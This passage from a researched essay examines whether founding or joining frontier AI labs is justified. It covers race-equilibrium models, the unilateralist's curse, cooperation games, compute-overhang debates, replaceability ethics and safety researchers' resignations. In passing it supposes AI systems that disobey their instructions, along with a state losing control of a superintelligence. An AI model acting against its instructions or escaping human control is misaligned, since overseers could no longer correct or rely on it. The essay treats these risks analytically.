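The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own safety level alone. When there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth more to the team than losing, by e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

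The other two cases give teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The leader therefore takes full precautions if its lead is at least e, and below that it takes more risks the closer its rival is.

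With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely, and teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capability or their own. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low, and that extra teams reduce the risk when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

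In both cases where teams know their own capability, the most capable team always wins. Cutting corners therefore makes the winner less careful without changing who builds the AI.

The model gives some support to founders who worry mainly about accidents. Brockman would rather see a rival win than have a catastrophe, which amounts to low enmity. Someone who founds a lab to keep a rival from controlling AGI has high enmity, and in the model will accept much more risk to win.

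The results depend on some strong assumptions. The first AI must be so powerful that coming second is worth little, and precautions must always slow a team down. The model also has no especially responsible team, since all the teams have the same values and each takes whatever precautions suit its circumstances. It therefore can't be used to judge whether a careful newcomer would make up for the harm of joining. But that harm could be large. If a third team joins two others with μ at 2, e at 1 and everyone's capability public, the chance of disaster in the model rises from 42% to 53%. These figures aren't a forecast, but an 11-point increase is far more than the 2.4-point limit for the lab in the first example.

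Later entrants add less risk. With μ and e both at 1 and no information, the third team adds about 17 points to the risk and the sixth adds about 3. A founder joining a crowded field can therefore claim a smaller d, but also has a smaller p.

### Why the most optimistic founder goes first

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves that a new lab would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such decisions lead to too much action, even when everyone means well. If several people could each do something alone, and each acts on their own estimate of its value, the person with the highest estimate decides whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its value.

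Suppose that N people are considering an action, and that each person's estimate of its value is the true value, V, plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the action is harmful, with V = −1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

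One remedy is for everyone to demand a margin of safety. In one of the paper's examples, where the true values are normally distributed around zero, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. A founder who thinks that p(r − s) is only slightly larger than d should therefore stay out. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information before deciding, holding a majority vote, or deferring to existing laws and institutions.

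The curse depends on three assumptions: people want the common good, their errors are independent, and the action has the same value whoever takes it. The last assumption fits the release of a dangerous virus's genetic sequence better than it fits the founding of a lab. Altman thought that his own lab would be good for the world, not that any new AGI lab would be. Still, people can be wrong about their own trustworthiness, and those who underestimate s or d are the most likely to start a lab.

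The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against the consensus have often done a lot of good, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle throughout history might not have had a net positive effect, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But unlike most of history's bad unilateral decisions, a bad decision about AGI might be one that society can't recover from. One commenter on the essay suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would let founders argue for a new lab but not start one on their own judgment.

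The same reasoning applies to people who can block a joint action. If a slowdown needs every leading lab to agree, the least worried lab can prevent it. If each lab independently has a 10% chance of refusing, an agreement among two labs fails 19% of the time, and one among six fails 47%. Each new lab therefore makes pacing, which the companies began to discuss in 2026, a little harder to arrange.

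### When holding back is rational

Labs can leave the equilibrium in Armstrong's model if they can agree on precautions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out when a company would keep to such an agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so cooperating companies can still compete on everything else.

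Let A be what a company gets if both it and its rival cooperate, B if it cooperates alone, C if it defects alone, and D if both defect. If t is the chance that the rival cooperates, the company should cooperate when:

tA + (1 − t)B > tC + (1 − t)D

Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 10 to a company, cooperating alone is worth 0, defecting alone is worth 8 and mutual defection is worth 2. The company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If defecting alone is worth 4 instead, that threshold falls to 25%. If it is worth 12, the company should defect however much it trusts its rival.

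Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, gain more from cooperating together, lose less by cooperating alone, and gain less from cheating. It is also easier when a race would be worse for everyone. A new competitor close behind the leaders weakens several of these conditions. Askell and colleagues note that when frontrunners are close, each gains more from cheating, so they have less reason to trust one another.

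The paper also describes an extreme race in which the winner might release a system it considers worse than nothing, because it expects the next company's system to be even worse. In this case the build-first argument results from the race itself, and every company in the race could make it at once.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If the same were true of AI, one more competitor would do much less harm. Their analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they admit might not exist, since later entrants often do better. They add that a single-round game is too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation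 and punish cheating. But real companies might not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

Armstrong's model, which seems to imply that labs should be secretive, is compatible with this one, which implies that they should be open, because the two concern different information. A lab has a reason to hurry if it knows how close a rival is, and a reason to take precautions if it knows the rival is taking them. Outside evaluators could in principle report on a lab's precautions without revealing how capable its next model is.

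Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If a state won the race but lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower, the system would threaten that state too. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

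They give an example that resembles the break-even condition. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. In the condition's terms, r is 20%, s is 10%, p is 100% and d is zero. A war or a rushed project would add to d. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

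The example also leaves out the option of neither country building. Katzke and Futerman argue that both would prefer this, so the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to. With A at 10, the example is a trust dilemma when C is 8 or 4, and a prisoner's dilemma when C is 12. Imperfect inspections can be enough in a trust dilemma, as long as they make each side confident enough that the other is holding back. The data centres needed to train AGI would be hard to hide unless developers learned to train it with much less computing power or across many sites.

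*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But the conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on what governments believe. A president who thinks that the risk of losing control is tiny, and that winning would bring lasting security, will prefer victory to shared restraint and so face a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually, because the leading country might then never gain a decisive advantage, which would reduce the reasons to race as well as the reasons to hold back.

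### Did the careful labs speed up the field?

Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". They argue that the founders sped up AI twice, first by building larger language models at OpenAI and then by starting a competing company.

The case about OpenAI relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). According to Hao, Dario Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to lengthen its lead. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on scaling laws, which showed every other lab that larger models would predictably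 be better. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 that June. Hao reports that this persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same.

Those managers mostly held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then declared a "code red" and merged its two main AI groups, and Chinese investors began funding very large models. Hao concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, would have spent so much on scaling before ChatGPT proved that it could pay. The critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

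At least one Anthropic employee disputes Hao's reliability on the company, but the order of events is public. It is good evidence that OpenAI sped up its rivals' spending, but weaker evidence about when they could have built the technology. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and Google had its own chatbots, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, which it chose not to release widely. Google could probably have launched something similar much sooner than it did. But this supports the critics in one respect, because Google was being careful and waiting until OpenAI, which was founded to be safer than Google, forced it to move.

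The case against founding Anthropic is harder to prove. The company kept its first model private in 2022, and ChatGPT started the boom before Anthropic had sold anything to the public. In 2023 it told investors that it planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more capable than any then available. It later became the first to offer some features, such as a model that could operate a computer, though even its critics don't consider the early features major advances. Jaan Tallinn, who led its first funding round, says the founders could easily have raised the money without him. If so, his investment did little to speed up the race, but the company itself may still have done so.

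### Weeks or years

The harm from speeding up the race depends on how much earlier AGI arrives and how much the lost preparation time would have lowered the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers that risk by two points, which is another invented number. The lab in the first example, with its allowance of 2.4 points, could then bring AGI forward by about 14 months before it did more harm than good.

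Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, argued with a critic about these quantities in early 2023, in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He and others had developed RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly for safety, and OpenAI used this training method to make ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, that this effect was mostly due to RLHF, and that total AI investment that year was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano replied that an increase of 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had probably done so by one to four weeks.

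At two points a year, the harm from four weeks is about 0.15 points. The critic thought this money was three to five times more harmful than other AI investment because more of it aimed directly at AGI. Five times the harm is still less than 0.8 points. But if OpenAI brought AGI forward by three years, the harm would be six points. The critics' guess of a few years is about chatbots, and nobody knows how much of that head start carries over to AGI.

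Both sides also made their guesses early in the boom. Anthropic's computing commitments alone, roughly $800 billion over several years, now exceed the critic's highest figure for the whole field's investment in 2023. If ChatGPT caused even a modest share of the later spending, the estimate of four weeks is probably too low.

Other people have tried to judge Anthropic as a whole. One forum critic scored the average AI company's effect at −100 for each dollar it spends, and Anthropic's at −75. This critic thinks that a superintelligence controlled by Anthropic would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that the harm the company does by adding to the competition outweighs this benefit. In the terms used here, r is greater than s, but p(r − s) is less than d. A more favourable commenter saw a 2% to 5% chance that Anthropic would directly cause an existential catastrophe, which corresponds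 to p × s (3.6% in the first example), and thought that the danger from other labs was higher. None of these people measured anything. Their disagreement is mostly about d, so better evidence about Anthropic's character wouldn't settle it.

### Was the speed harmful?

Defenders of the labs often reply that the progress would have come soon anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this a dangerous argument and says the downsides are much greater than they look. Christiano also rejects the simplest form of the argument. He thought other companies would eventually have used RLHF, but he wrote that doing things sooner "matters a lot", and that people have to weigh the time lost against the good done.

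A different reply is that releasing AI gradually helps society adapt. People saw what language models could do in 2022 and had several years to argue about them before the models could do a skilled worker's job. ChatGPT probably did more to interest governments in AI safety than a decade of papers had. This benefit is real, but it comes from releasing models in small steps, which a lab can do slowly, so it is a better reason to show people existing models than to build the next one sooner.

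*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* quotes Altman's claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because a smaller "compute overhang" would have built up by then. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* proposes that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, a developer who waits five years can buy about 5.4 times as much for the same money. A breakthrough at that point might produce a sudden jump that nobody was ready for, whereas developers who had used the chips all along would have reached the same level in steps.

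Christiano thinks this effect was real. He guesses that OpenAI's early work, by reducing the overhang, did more good than all the extra safety research that slower AI progress would have allowed. One defender of the frontier labs prefers a slow takeoff to a late one, because safety researchers learn most from systems that are close to AGI. If they are right, part of d could be negative, and a new competitor might reduce the risk by speeding up AI progress.

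The labs' own demand for chips weakens the overhang argument, because when labs buy more chips, Nvidia and its suppliers build more and invest in better ones. OpenAI's success used up some of the spare computing power, but it also paid for much more. Altman has sought huge investments in chip manufacturing, which *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* considers inconsistent with wanting a smaller overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument "pretty bad" in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think people are so far from solving alignment that racing ahead would be suicidal.

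An overhang is most dangerous if developers stop for a while and then rush to use everything that has built up. A government or an agreement that limited the size of training runs could raise the limit in steps, so that developers could use newer chips without a sudden jump. A lab that slows down alone can't arrange that, because its rivals decide how fast to use the chips it doesn't buy.

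## "If I don't take the job, someone else will": the argument made by individual staff

A founder decides whether a lab will exist, while a researcher with a job offer decides only whether to join a lab that will carry on either way. Researchers therefore adapt each premise of the build-first argument. The first becomes "the company will do this work whether or not I join", and the second becomes "I would do it more carefully than the person they'd hire instead". The third becomes a claim about what an employee can learn or influence from inside, and the fourth becomes the claim that one person's work won't speed up AGI by enough to matter.

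The first premise is much easier to defend when individual staff make the argument. Nobody can be sure what Google would have done without OpenAI, but Anthropic plainly won't close because one person turns down a job there. The possible gains are also smaller, since one employee among thousands seldom decides how careful a company is.

People who join frontier labs despite fearing AGI give several reasons, which are easy to run together:

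- Someone else would do the same work, so joining does little harm. This claim is known as replaceability.
- Some safety research needs the newest models, which only the companies have.
- An employee can influence how the company trains and releases its models.
- Working inside a lab teaches people things that they can't learn from outside.
- Anyone who turns out to be wrong can leave.

Amodei once faced the same decision. He went into AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, but he recalls that the risks soon raised the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology. This argument from influence works only for someone whose choices make a difference, which is the opposite of what the replaceability argument requires.

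### How replaceable a researcher is

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. If a company had a fixed number of jobs and a queue of equally good candidates, the counterfactual impact of taking a job there would be close to zero.

Most labour markets aren't like that, and basic economics gives a way to estimate how far a recruit adds to the workforce. Let e_s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of willing researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Let e_d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the number of researchers that companies want falls when pay rises by 1%. When one more person enters the market, pay drops slightly, a few others go elsewhere, and total employment rises by:

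e_d / (e_s + e_d)

With a fixed number of posts, the elasticity of demand (e_d) is zero and the newcomer adds nothing. If the elasticity of supply (e_s) is 4 and e_d is 1, each newcomer adds a fifth of a researcher. If few people can do the work and companies want as many as they can get, e_s might be 0.5 and e_d might be 2, in which case each newcomer adds four-fifths of a researcher.

The market for leading AI researchers looks more like the last case. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but offers anywhere near that size would make little sense if the next candidate were nearly as good. A junior engineer is easier to replace, and the replacement may increasingly be an AI model. By Anthropic's count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI development tasks.

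The formula leaves out what happens to the person who would otherwise have got the job. They might join a rival lab and do the same harm there, or they might go into safety research. The formula also assumes that researchers are much alike, but the best-known philosophical example of replaceability depends on the candidates being different.

### George and the bandits

Bernard Williams introduced George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George is an unemployed chemist with a doctorate, poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away. He says the job will go instead to a man who has no such scruples and will probably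 pursue the research with greater zeal than George would.

If only the results matter, George should obviously take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams thought George should refuse, but his main objection was to the utilitarian reasoning, which treats George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to add up, when it is one of the commitments his life is built around. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. Someone who drops his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results has lost what Williams called integrity.

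George has an unusually strong case for accepting the job because he knows who would replace him and what that man would do, which a researcher at an AI lab seldom knows. George would also help by working without enthusiasm, but an AI researcher who planned to do the same would have to deceive the company and would probably lose the job.

Jonathan Glover took up replaceability more directly in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), which also considers a scientist who accepts weapons work because someone else would do it. He was less sympathetic than Williams to people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean. He thought that if a replacement would do exactly the same thing, someone who judges acts by their results has to look for the difference in side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

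Glover's more famous point concerns effects that are too small to notice. A hundred bandits find a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes a different villager's bowl, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the loss of any single bean. Every bandit can then say that he made no difference to anyone, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm still counts as a share.

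The work of a large research staff resembles the second raid. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2,000 capability researchers together bring AGI forward by five years, and that each lost year of preparation adds two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Together they add ten points of risk, or 0.005 points each, which in a world of eight billion people is an expected 400,000 deaths per researcher. If replacements would have done 95% of the work anyway, the figure is still 20,000. On assumptions anything like these, replacement would have to be almost perfect for the harm to be negligible.

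### Safety researchers and capability researchers

The argument that someone else would take the job can only help to excuse work that does harm. If a safety researcher's replacement would do the job equally well, joining achieves nothing, so safety researchers have to claim that they are hard to replace. Capability researchers who fear AGI can use the excuse only if they are easy to replace, so it is weakest for the most gifted of them, whom companies also try hardest to hire.

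Some people could consistently claim both that they are replaceable and that their presence makes a difference. An engineer might write the same code as anyone else but be much more likely to notice a dangerous result and report it. Still, that engineer has to be right that the replacement would have done the ordinary work just as fast and would have kept quiet.

Safety researchers also have a further problem, because their work can improve a company's products. OpenAI used RLHF, which Christiano and others developed partly for safety, to train ChatGPT. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues more generally that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. He thinks good work of a particular kind can outweigh this effect, but that people have to check case by case and allow for their own bias.

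80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has become more cautious about replaceability. Its co-founder William MacAskill argued in a 2014 paper, "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference", that a well-paid job in a controversial industry could do more good than charity work if the employee gave enough money away, partly because someone else would otherwise do any harm the job involved. In 2015 his co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote that replaceability mattered less than the organisation had suggested, because taking a job usually increases the total number of people doing that work. In 2017 the pair advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases.

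The 80,000 Hours career review on working at leading AI companies, first published in 2023, gives the verdict "it's complicated". It says that such a job could be the best option for some readers and seriously harmful for others, depending on the role. After the departures from OpenAI in 2024, Conor Barnes, who ran the organisation's job board, wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, and that the board would now list only the company's information security and direct safety jobs. The argument about replaceability supports roughly this distinction between roles. Readers still have to judge how much good a safety job does at a company that 80,000 Hours no longer trusted.

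### Joe Carlsmith: joining with objections

In November 2025, Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one of the fullest explanations anyone has given for joining a lab. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, studying how AI might destroy or disempower humanity. He was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and was not sure this was the right decision.

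His reasons were mostly about access and learning. He thought the job suited his background, and that the instructions companies write for their models might matter in ways nobody had foreseen. He had also been writing about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to see how development worked in practice. He acknowledged a serious objection to the job, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that.

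He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might well play an important part in this. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might develop it anyway. He added that people could misuse this excuse, for example if they mainly wanted to be "part of the action".

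Carlsmith then responded to objections to joining Anthropic. He answered the charge that the company does more harm than good by saying that he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it, though a fair comparison would have to account for what its staff would be doing instead. He also did not think this question settled his own decision, since a good person can do good work inside a harmful institution. He told people who wanted him to campaign for restraint from outside that a slowdown only buys time for safety research, which someone still has to do. He had no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety, and he accepted that he was making this worse.

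Other objections were about how the job might affect him. Under his agreement with Anthropic, the company had to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If the job still kept him from writing as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He promised to keep his spending low enough that he could afford both to quit and to see his Anthropic shares lose value.

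When a reader asked why he would take shares at all, he agreed that they created a conflict of interest, because a safety decision that cost the company money would also cost him money. But he wanted money to give away, to support a family and to pay for his own projects, so his best guess was that he should accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

One commenter called the post a "full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same objections differently. The second reading is fairer, because Carlsmith answered nearly all of them. But several of his answers depend on how he expected himself or the company to behave later, which a reader in 2025 couldn't check.

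In March 2026 he published his argument for restraining AI development, so the agreement about writing seems to have held for at least four months. He had also written that he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when it would cripple the company commercially. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February was costly but not crippling. His justification for building superintelligence now looks more conditional, because it depends on rivals who would build it anyway, and in 2026 the leading companies began to discuss limits that would bind all of them.

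Carlsmith considered a related objection, that if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic should stop, as it would want every lab to do. He replied that some competitors say they will charge ahead regardless of what others do, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. He still thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and he wished he were more confident that the company would do so.

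### Nicholas Carlini: a company, a nonprofit or a university

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or break AI models, left Google DeepMind after seven years for reasons that had little to do with the race to AGI. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he believed research on security flaws should be public by default. DeepMind's leaders had made it increasingly hard to get papers approved, and he wrote that he had managed to publish only by pushing his work through regardless of the rules.

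He spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a university post, and a new security nonprofit that several funders were interested in supporting. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others on theirs, which is much of what a professor or nonprofit head does. Finally, he could leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone else if it turned out to be terrible, whereas founding a nonprofit or becoming a professor would commit him for two or three years.

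Carlini checked what he could by speaking to people at every level of Anthropic for well over twenty hours, and found that they shared his views on publishing safety research. He admitted that he had received assurances other recruits might not get, and that he didn't fully trust the company because, he said, nobody should fully trust any company. He committed to a year.

Being able to leave is a good reason to try a job, provided leaving stays easy. Colleagues, status and unvested shares make leaving harder over time. Leaving also doesn't undo what a person has contributed, which matters little if they published security research but a good deal if they made a model more capable.

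Carlini's plan for reconsidering fits poorly with the build-first argument. In March 2025 he did not expect full AGI within two or three years, though he was very uncertain. He wrote that if it looked possible a year later, he should probably rethink his decision completely. By the companies' reasoning, that is when careful people are most needed inside a lab. He was still at Anthropic in February 2026, when he published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer.

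### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If anything, he said, executives and senior researchers played this down to the press and were more frightened in private.

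Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were locked in a race to build AGI first, because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option. He also thought that a private company should not take such a gamble on the world's behalf.

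He was fairly hopeful about an alternative, writing that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more feasible, although preventing a global race might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended with an appeal to researchers at the labs, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. They could carry on with their work because "it's happening anyway", he wrote, or they could use the moment "to call for different conditions".

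Current staff publicly agreed with him. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

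Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several other replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying", so at least some people there understood the stakes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic insisted that he and his colleagues were scared and that this was not a marketing trick. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

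Coxon had been at Anthropic only briefly; *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives figures ranging from six weeks to four months. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction but defends Coxon against false claims about his career, noting that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years. Marcus accepts him as a witness to what people at the labs think, though this does not show that they are right. Coxon's account of Anthropic would be weak evidence alone, but Hubinger and Marks, who knew the company better, supported his account.

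Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face attack had helped spur him to speak. Some outside experts drew a more modest lesson from the recent incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security failures and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He also said alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field.

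*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents Coxon and Hubinger as judging the same reasoning differently. Coxon found it too weak to keep working under, and Hubinger found it good enough. But Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's job is to make them safer, so a person could think that each of them made the right choice. Coxon's appeal to "lab researchers" did not distinguish between the two kinds of work, and it has much more force for people who make models more capable.

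Amodei published his call to slow down four days after the resignation. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. paddo concludes that the two men really disagree about who should be in charge. Karpf similarly asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei answered part of this complaint by offering to let outside evaluators in and calling for government involvement, but Anthropic would still be building in the meantime.

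### What resignations have changed

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic to do similar work. He had lost faith in one company but still acted on the belief that a careful lab is worth working for. Coxon rejected even that belief, and Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

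Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left a few weeks before Leike because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and with Lifland and others wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which an AI race ends badly. He has probably influenced the public debate more since leaving than he could have as an employee who needed OpenAI's approval to speak.

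Researchers and executives have left for other reasons in 2026:

- Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril from AI and from several other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.
- Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.
- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, left in March over its deal with the Pentagon.
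- Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in the summer.

Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to particular decisions that OpenAI could have reversed while still racing to build AGI. Benton thought he could do more for safety as an outsider. A count of resignations would therefore overstate how many insiders have rejected the build-first argument.

The clearest effect of any of these departures was on OpenAI's exit terms. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the agreements. In June, he and other current and former staff published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk. The letter was one of several influences on SB 53, the 2025 California law that protects certain employees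 who report catastrophic dangers.

Leike's resignation achieved less. OpenAI dissolved his team and has never shown that it kept its promise on computing power. It set up its Safety and Security Committee about two weeks after he resigned, but it was also trying to repair its reputation after several other embarrassments that month.

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's, according to paddo, who attributes the difference to the staff who confirmed what Coxon said. The numbers these staff gave were not new, since the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts already put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. But it was new for the person in charge of alignment science at a leading company to give a higher figure and say the company had no plan,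 which Hubinger could do because he had stayed.

Whether Coxon changed what the companies did is less clear. Amodei's essay came out four days after the thread and shared its main concerns. But in July more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow down, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. The resignation may have affected the timing and tone of the announcement more than its contents. Two and a half months later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and delayed a training run. The temporary ban Coxon suggested has not happened.

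His departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, because one person is easier to replace than a whole staff. In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave together. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for a way to slow down AI, but did not say they would stop working if nobody provided one.

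## Who joins AI labs, and why: surveys, interviews and job moves

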